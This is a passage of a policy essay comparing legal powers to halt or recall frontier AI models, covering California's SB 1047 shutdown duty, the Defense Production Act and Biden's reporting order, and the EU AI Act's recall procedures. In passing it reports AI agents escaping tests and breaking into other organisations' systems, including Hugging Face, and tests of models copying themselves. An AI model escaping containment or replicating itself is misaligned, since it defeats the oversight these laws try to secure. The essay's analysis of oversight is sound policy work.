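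The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would let the department demand a model's code, training data and parameters. It would bar anyone from deploying a covered model without taking part in testing and handing over what officials asked for. A developer that complied could deploy the model even if it did badly in the tests.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill gave the department no actual regulatory oversight and no new money. It still called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of its disclosure duty and fines, and predicted that it would become active regulation.

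The sponsors were at least open to that. They asked the department to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight and to update its advice every year. If artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seemed likely to arise, the department was to include nationalisation among the options it considered. The programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 is best read as a way for legislators to gather evidence before deciding on a stop power. Gathering evidence first would probably have produced a better-informed law, but in the meantime the government would have had no power to act on what the tests found.

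### California's "full shutdown"

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, taking a different approach from all three federal texts. He told Politico he wanted to get ahead of the risks from powerful models, which lawmakers had failed to do with social media.

The final bill required a developer to build the capability for a prompt "full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, and no longer running the model or any modified versions under the developer's control. The developer also had to write down the conditions for a shutdown, taking into account the disruption it might cause to critical infrastructure.

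The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supplied computing power. Large cloud providers would have needed the ability to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. This would have given the state a second company to turn to if the developer was slow or unwilling to act.

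No official could have ordered a shutdown directly. California's attorney general would have had to sue the developer for violating the act and ask a judge for an injunction. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so in urgent cases, but proving a violation might have been harder than getting a quick ruling. If a developer had followed every written requirement and its model still began helping attackers, the attorney general would have had to argue that keeping the model running breached the developer's general duty to take reasonable care.

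The attorney general could also have sought civil penalties, but only for violations that had caused actual harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

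Critics called the shutdown duty in SB 1047 a kill switch, the label that had damaged the federal cybersecurity bill in 2010. The company would have controlled the shutdown, and the state would have needed a court order to force one. Reason described an earlier version of the bill as letting a new state division block research outright. The version the legislature passed had no such division and would have let developers begin training without anyone's approval.

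### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 went through three committees in each chamber. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Opposition grew over the summer, as developers, investors and academics began to study the text. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier models. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked the governor to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

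Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the governor to approve it.

The AI developer Anthropic changed the bill the most. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and in August they adopted several of its requests. They removed the proposed state division and the criminal penalty for lying to it, and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, but kept the shutdown requirement. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

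The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to the large models' most basic functions, whether or not the models were used in risky settings.

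If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, as Newsom argued, a law should cover more models, but limiting it to risky settings, as he also suggested, would make it cover fewer uses. The two complaints are compatible only if the danger lies mainly in how people use a model. Wiener's supporters thought it lay mainly in what the model could do, since a developer cannot know who will use it to plan an attack. Newsom did not object specifically to the shutdown requirement.

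Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The legislature did not attempt an override, and had not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

### From shutdown to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, with Li among its leaders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published that June, emphasised transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting. Wiener wrote a narrower bill with the same priorities, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

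SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and it sets no particular standard for their safety plans. If a company reports that it has lost control of a model, SB 53 does not give the officials who receive the report the power to make the company shut the model down.

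New York's legislators also started with a stronger bill. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to National Law Review, such incidents included theft or escape of a model's parameters and a model acting without a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm.

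New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it on the California model, without the deployment ban. The findings in the amending bill justify the law by the need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

By August 2026 three states had passed laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The third appears to be Illinois, whose SB 315 requires outside audits as well as disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and by August 2026 the company was proposing that Congress turn the state rules into federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the measures in OpenAI's June blueprint.

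Disclosure helps officials use an emergency power by giving them evidence they would otherwise lack. Canada's minister would have depended on similar reports. But the states collected this evidence without giving anyone the power to act on it quickly. The requirement to be able to shut down a model did not return until July 2026, in a federal bill described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

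### Incumbents, open models and ageing thresholds

Many people suspected that Altman wanted a licensing agency because his company could afford the paperwork and newcomers could not. The model bill gave some grounds for this suspicion, since its permit judges would have considered an applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz feared that officials could use those criteria to shut out newcomers or people they disliked.

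The usual reply is that a high threshold excludes small companies. Hardly any start-up spends $100 million training one model, so SB 1047 would have applied to almost none of them. The model bill, whose threshold was a hundred times lower, offered fee exemptions and a form of under two pages for specialised systems such as weather forecasting. This was much less demanding than the full permit process, though it fell short of the full exemption Green-Lowe claimed for such systems.

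The largest developers' opposition to SB 1047 also weakens the suspicion, at least for that bill. They might still have preferred a licence to a duty of care that a court would apply after a disaster, because a licence can help a company defend itself in court. Altman's view had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

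Open models, whose developers publish the parameters, are a harder problem because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The model bill required officials to weigh the benefits of openness fairly, but by Mowshowitz's count, an open model could not meet five of the eight deployment criteria. On that reading, the agency would have had to refuse every high-concern open model or ignore its own criteria.

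Wiener dealt with the problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers could then comply, but they could also put a model beyond the reach of a shutdown by publishing it. The only effective time to stop an open model is before release, which is an argument for the kind of review in S. 5616. Defenders of open models answer that outside researchers find flaws a developer has missed, and that a ban would concentrate the technology in a few companies. Both points are true of most models, but they do little to justify publishing one that has helped testers design a weapon.

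R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, illustrated Newsom's worry about smaller models. It rivalled OpenAI's best on several tests of reasoning. DeepSeek had built it on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This was about one-thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047 and both Senate bills, though above the one in the model bill.

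A supporter of thresholds could reply that the most capable models still tend to use the most computation, and that officials can update the threshold. The model bill required its agency to review the permit thresholds every year, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. S. 5616 would have left changes to Congress, with recommendations from the Commerce Secretary at least once every two years. That would have given legislators more control over the law's scope, but the figure would probably have been out of date.

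Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies, regardless of which models they make. Officials would see a company's unreleased models and research as well as its products, but a new company with one very dangerous model could escape such a law. SB 53 combines company and model criteria, reserving its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had also favoured combining training computation with other measures.

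### Sacramento and Washington compared

California held the fullest legislative debate on an AI shutdown measure in this period. Legislators spent nearly seven months on SB 1047, amended it repeatedly in response to outside criticism and recorded how each member voted. They never voted separately on the shutdown requirement, but the bill covered little besides frontier models and a public computing project, so the votes on it are fairly good evidence of support for the requirement. Opponents argued against the bill in committee as well as in the press, which civil liberties groups had not managed to do with the cybersecurity bill in 2010.

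Congress did far less with the federal proposals. The model bill had no sponsor when Reason criticized it. Romney introduced S. 5616 fifteen days before that Congress ended and he retired, so no committee had a realistic chance to consider it. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. The bill trackers differ on S. 2938. LegisLetter records nothing after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, while The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee. Neither records a vote.

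A shortage of committee time does not fully explain this, because the Commerce Committee advanced other AI bills. In July 2024 it approved a bill on AI standards and research, which LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) tracks. It formally reported another, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), the day before Romney introduced his. Neither would have made a frontier developer wait for the government's permission, and senators had not advanced any bill that would have given officials licensing power or a pre-release veto.

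Federal officials began controlling releases anyway. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on "unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress called the emerging system "de facto licensing". S. 5616 would at least have required the Under Secretary to give Congress the scoring rubrics and explain each refusal to the developer.

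## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, about seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, without waiting for Congress to create a licensing agency. His Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law on industrial supply. The order compelled companies to hand over information but gave nobody the power to stop a training run.

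### A law to make companies produce

President Truman signed the Defense Production Act on 8 September 1950, after North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Its seven titles were meant to shift civilian industry to war production while limiting inflation. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them expire in 1953: the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and restrict consumer and property loans.

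The requisition power would have been the most useful of the four against a dangerous model, because it let the government take property outright. But the power came with conditions, and in *Youngstown* the government admitted it had not met them before seizing the steel mills.

Only Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act remain. Under Title I, the president can make a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what terms. Title III lets him help companies expand through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including the power to gather information under section 705.

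The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that he can do so when he "deems" it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" over the years to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it would plausibly cover a model that could help someone black out a city.

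Presidents of both parties have relied on this breadth. Biden used the Act to support clean energy. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in a rare-earths mining company under Title III, which does not mention buying shares. In October 2026 the Trump administration used the Act to fund a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). The same month it planned to use the Act to raise fuel output, though experts cited by CBS News in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) doubted that this would lower prices. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) complains that a law for mobilising industry in wartime has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

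### At least 53 renewals

The Act has always had an expiration date, so Congress has to keep voting to retain it. In principle, this is a stronger check than the National Emergencies Act, under which the president alone can continue an emergency. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, but the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* points out that some of those renewals changed little or nothing except the date.

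Congress has also let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably keep placing orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list Section 705 among them. An AI reporting rule based on Section 705 could therefore lose its legal authority because of an unrelated budget fight.

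The law that ended the 2025 lapse extended the Act only to 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The next extension, to 11 December 2026, was one sentence in a stopgap spending bill. That sentence comes between provisions on overseas food aid and on fees for regulating chemicals in the draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, but members were voting on whether to keep the whole government funded.

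At the start of December 2026, the Act was due to expire in a little over a week. The White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve H.R. 7688, a more considered renewal of the Defense Production Act. It would extend the Act to September 2031 and let the president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it seems, because the president can declare a national emergency on his own judgment. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit government control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

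### What Biden's order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The term referred to large general-purpose models that might perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

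A developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from attack. It had to state who owned and held the model's parameters and how it guarded them. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a system's dangerous abilities and flaws, and explain what it had done in response. Until the government issued guidance on such testing, the results had to include any tests of whether the model could copy itself or help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or manipulate events.

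Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. Biden set interim thresholds and told the Commerce Secretary to update them regularly. The department proposed some changes in September 2024:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ |
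| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ | More than 10²³, through a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | More than 10²⁰, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and no single-site condition |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because they are usually much smaller than chatbots. The cluster threshold was high for its time. An Nvidia H100, then a leading training chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly used, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to qualify. By dropping the single-site condition, the department would have stopped owners from avoiding the rule by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings.

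### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. It proposed a permanent rule on 11 September and gave the public 30 days to comment. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

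Every quarter, a company would have had to report any covered training run or cluster it was planning for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials would usually have learned of a run before it began, but not always. A company that filed its report on 15 April, and five days later decided to start a run on 1 May, would not have had to mention it until 15 July. The training could have ended before the company's detailed answers were due in August.

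The sanction was also weak. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information under section 705 is $10,000, although an offender can also go to prison for up to a year. A company that defied an order issued under the electricity grid power would face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

If a developer had reported that its unfinished model could copy itself onto other computers, officials could have asked more questions and demanded answers within seven days. They would have needed another law to make the developer pause, because neither the order nor the proposed rule gave them that power.

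The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could require the reports again with a new order. Trump's own order on advanced AI, issued in June 2026, relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

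### Could Title I stop a training run?

Title I has no foreign-interest test like IEEPA's, but Congress wrote it to make companies produce things. A president who wanted to halt a training run would have to use it for the opposite purpose.

The president could try to displace a training run by having the Defense Department place a priority order for computing with the data centre's owner, who would have to fulfil it before other customers' work. If the order used every chip, the developer would have to wait. At $2 an hour for each chip, a cluster of 100,000 would cost the department $4.8 million a day. The department would also need genuine defence work to run on the chips, and the developer could continue training elsewhere.

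The power to allocate looks more promising, because the president may allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. In November 1951 the National Production Authority, which then ran these controls, used this power to stop the manufacture of colour television sets for general sale. The ban lasted until March 1953. But the agency imposed it to save scarce materials for the war, not because it considered the sets dangerous.

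That difference would probably matter in court. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced chips might well qualify. But a finding that chips are scarce would justify sending them to the armed forces or their suppliers, not leaving them idle because officials feared what one customer was building.

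Government lawyers could answer that halting one training run does not control general distribution, so the president need only consider the halt necessary for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. That reading is possible, but a court that had just refused to find a tariff power in IEEPA would probably ask why Congress had hidden a power to ban research in a law about supplying armies. H.R. 7688 would not settle the matter, because it limits when officials can use Title I but does not specify whether they can use it to stop something merely because it is dangerous.

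### The California pipeline

The Trump administration read the Act very broadly in March 2026, when the Energy Department used it to order Sable Offshore, a Texas company, to restart an oil pipeline on the California coast. The line had been shut since 2015, when it ruptured and spilled more than 100,000 gallons of crude oil near Santa Barbara. Sable bought it in 2024 but had been unable to satisfy state regulators and courts. The Energy Department argued that California's dependence on imported oil threatened military fuel supplies, and the Justice Department said an order under the Act would override the state laws blocking the restart. California officials disputed this.

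The company already wanted to restart the pipeline, and the order mainly helped it get past state obstacles. That is very different from asking a factory to make shells before refrigerators, but the government was still telling a company to operate a pipeline. In 2026, the Defense Department also threatened to use the Act to get the AI developer Anthropic to supply its technology.

On this reading, the Act might be more useful for preventing an AI shutdown than for causing one. Suppose California had enacted SB 1047 and its attorney general had persuaded a judge to order the shutdown of a model that the armed forces were using. The federal government could have ordered the developer to keep the model running and argued, as it did over the pipeline, that federal law prevailed. The Act, which Congress last renewed in one sentence, could therefore let a federal official override a shutdown power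 that a state legislature had debated for months.

### Whether Congress had agreed to AI reporting

Critics of Biden's order, including Republican politicians and free-market groups, argued that he had used a law about war production to regulate software, and that Congress had never debated AI reporting under the Act. In March 2024, two months after the mandatory survey began, a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing entitled "White House Overreach on AI". The witnesses included Neil Chilson, who also criticized the Center for AI Policy's model bill.

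Defenders pointed to the wording of section 705. The president may obtain information by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise" from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. The section expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security already used it to survey manufacturers about their finances, staff and research.

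In its 2024 proposal, the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies were developing the most capable models, whether those models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The bureau also said the government had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

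This argument is persuasive for most of what the order demanded. A government that plans to put a model in a fighter aircraft has an obvious reason to ask who made the model and how well it works. The argument is weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself, which look more like safety regulation than a study of industrial supply. The bureau answered that the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment or safeguards to counter such dangers. No court ruled on the point. The major questions doctrine would probably not have helped a developer much, since 5,000 hours of paperwork for at most 15 large companies is hardly of vast economic importance.

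The defenders' other argument, that Congress had repeatedly renewed the Act, is weaker. The renewal in force when Biden signed his order dated from August 2018, two months after OpenAI published its first GPT model. Congress next renewed the Act in November 2025, ten months after Trump revoked the order. Congress therefore never voted to renew it while developers had a duty to report. It did amend the Act in December 2023, to help British and Australian companies qualify for support, and did not change section 705. But that amendment was a small part of a huge defence bill.

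Officials cannot publish what companies report under section 705 unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. People who commented on the proposed rule in 2024 could not see the results of the January survey.

H.R. 7688 gives defenders of using section 705 on AI developers better support than any past renewal. Its sponsors wrote it after the government had used the section that way, and their changes to the section do not exclude reports on AI models. The bill would bar presidents from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information and would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer to $100,000. As of mid-August 2026, however, it had no Senate counterpart, according to the Congressional Research Service.

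## The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and fine a developer that refuses. No American president clearly has this power under the Defense Production Act. The Commission's power took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had questioned dozens of companies, but no order against a model had become public.

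### Which models the power covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Developers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce risks that could spread across the EU, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

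Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. DeepSeek's R1, at roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been under the threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it. Officials could not have done so under the US Senate bills.

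A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Companies book computing power well ahead, so the Commission should usually hear of a large model before training ends.

### From an alert to a recall

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission isn't required to act on an alert and can act without one.

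The European Commission's usual first step is to request information from the developer, who must answer. Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose and to set a deadline.

After consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92 if the developer's answers were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, lets officials demand the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging so that it can't see what they test. The original AIDA would not have given Canada's minister comparable powers.

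*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to make three kinds of request to a model's developer "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request that the developer comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or take "mitigation measures" if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

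Read literally, the article requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking for mitigation measures, such as a better safety filter, but not before taking the model off the market. A court would probably not allow a recall on weak evidence, because EU law obliges officials to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. But a developer facing a recall would have to rely on that general principle, because the article itself offers little help.

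The word "request" is also misleading, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply. The request is in effect an emergency order with no expiry date and no renewal requirement.

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Most cases will probably end this way, because a developer would rather choose its own safeguards than lose the European market, and officials would avoid a lawsuit.

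The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes back or disables what customers already have. For a model on the developer's own servers, both mean ending customers' access. Neither can retrieve parameters that people have already downloaded.

Either way, the order applies only to the EU market. The developer could go on serving American customers from the same data centre, and one of them could use the model to attack a hospital in Spain. A recall protects well against harm done by or to the model's European users, but much less well against a model that can help attackers anywhere.

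### The urgent version

On 20 July, thirteen days before it could enforce these rules, the Commission adopted an implementing regulation that gave it a faster power. Article 5(3) of the regulation, published the next day, allows interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

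This power is close to a provisional order, except that the regulation sets no time limit. It is narrower than it seems because it depends on a breach, and a dangerous capability is not itself a breach. If a developer had tested for the danger, reported it honestly and taken sensible precautions, officials might struggle to find a rule it had broken.

The legal basis is open to challenge too. The EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms themselves provide for interim measures, but the AI Act contains no such clause for general-purpose models. It only authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A developer could argue that a power to block a product goes beyond such arrangements. The Commission would probably cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 case in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission's competition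 powers included urgent interim measures, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. However, the Court limited such measures to what was temporary and indispensable.

### Fines and the courts

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

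The Commission can fine a developer for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or breaking the Act's other rules (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine a developer that ignores a recall, whereas Canada's AIDA did not expressly allow fines for ignoring a stop order. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

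Fines take time because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may not exceed 50 pages. The company can ask to see the evidence against it. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each new step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

A developer can challenge an order or a fine in the EU's General Court within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure and got the facts right. On complex technical questions they usually intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error, so they would be unlikely to assess a model's danger themselves. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

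A recall stays in force while the developer challenges it in court, unless the court's president suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer would have to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges do not normally count lost money as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. The General Court took more than four years to rule on Google's challenge to a June 2017 competition decision, and the case ended only in September 2024. If a challenge to a recall took that long, the model would be obsolete before the judges ruled.

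### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot on sale in the EU starts giving users working instructions for taking over a water plant's controls. A security researcher notices and sends the evidence to the AI Office.

Officials would probably call the developer first, and a cooperative developer might block the instructions the same day. If the developer disputed the evidence, the formal steps would look roughly like this. Of these steps, the Act sets a fixed period only for the hearing, through Article 94, which applies the EU's general rules on product safety. The other times are estimates.

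| Step | What the Commission needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A stated legal basis and purpose | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Evaluation | Inadequate answers, or a systemic risk to investigate, and consultation with the AI Board | 4 to 13 weeks |
| Structured dialogue | Nothing, because the step is optional | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Hearing | A draft measure and its grounds | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent |
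| Decision to recall | Evidence that a recall is necessary and appropriate | 1 to 2 weeks |

The total is between 11 and 25 weeks. The lower figure may be optimistic, because the Commission sent its first information requests in late August 2026 and was still analysing the answers on 9 November, about 11 weeks later.

To justify the recall, officials would have to show that the instructions worked, that the harm could be serious, and that a milder step would not be enough. The last point would be the hardest to prove. The developer would say it could filter out questions about water plants, so officials would need test results showing that users could get round the filter.

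If people were already using the instructions, the Commission could move much faster. It could skip the information request and the evaluation, since Article 93 does not expressly require either before a recall. It could also postpone the hearing because of the urgency, provided it heard the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviewed its decision. If the evidence also suggested a breach of the Act, it could use an interim measure instead. In principle, either route could take only days. But officials have never used either one, so the law is untested, and the company would have excellent lawyers.

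### Models that are not yet on the market

The incidents that led Europeans to ask about recalls in 2026 happened during testing. In July, more than 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Google and Anthropic reported that their models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as a test of the law, amid doubt over whether it covers models that escape from testing.

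The AI Act's text strongly supports critics who say it does not cover models before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception, and gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes the matching passage in the Act's preamble. In September four members of the European Parliament wrote that the rules did not apply to "the research, testing or development phase" and that this left Europeans unprotected. One of them was Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, The New Indian Express reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

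The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier claimed that officials can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also reported that the Commission can evaluate a model before release.

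The Act's text also supports applying it before release. Developers must notify the Commission about a large model while they are still building it, which would be odd if the Act did not apply until release. Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission can also argue that a test that breaks into a real company's servers is more than a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale.

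The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A duty to manage risk may well begin during training, as the Commission says, but that doesn't mean officials can order the training to stop. Recall and withdrawal apply only to a model that customers can already use, and a restriction covers only "making available on the market". The Commission's best tool against an unreleased model would be a mitigation measure. Article 93 does not define the term, and it could perhaps include a pause. But the Commission would first need an evaluation, and it would have to persuade a court that the exclusion for research and development did not apply.

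The Commission could more easily stop an unreleased model from going on sale in Europe, since the implementing regulation expressly allows that for an apparent breach. For the hypothetical training run in Texas, it could probably do no more than threaten to keep the finished model out. The threat might be enough, because the EU is too large a market for most developers to give up. Two bills in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would allow emergency orders that apply directly to training.

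The Commission's authority over internal use is even less certain. The preamble exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles. If staff in San Francisco used an unreleased model to write software for European customers, the Commission could argue that it had authority over the model, but that argument might fail.

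Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned that a developer could get around even a valid order by saying it had shut down the offending model and was using a different one. Pandit suggested measures aimed at the company's practices, such as cutting its models' access to the internet until it had fixed the problem.

### How the recall clause entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It let national authorities withdraw or recall dangerous AI systems, as EU product laws commonly do, but this power was aimed at finished products with a particular use.

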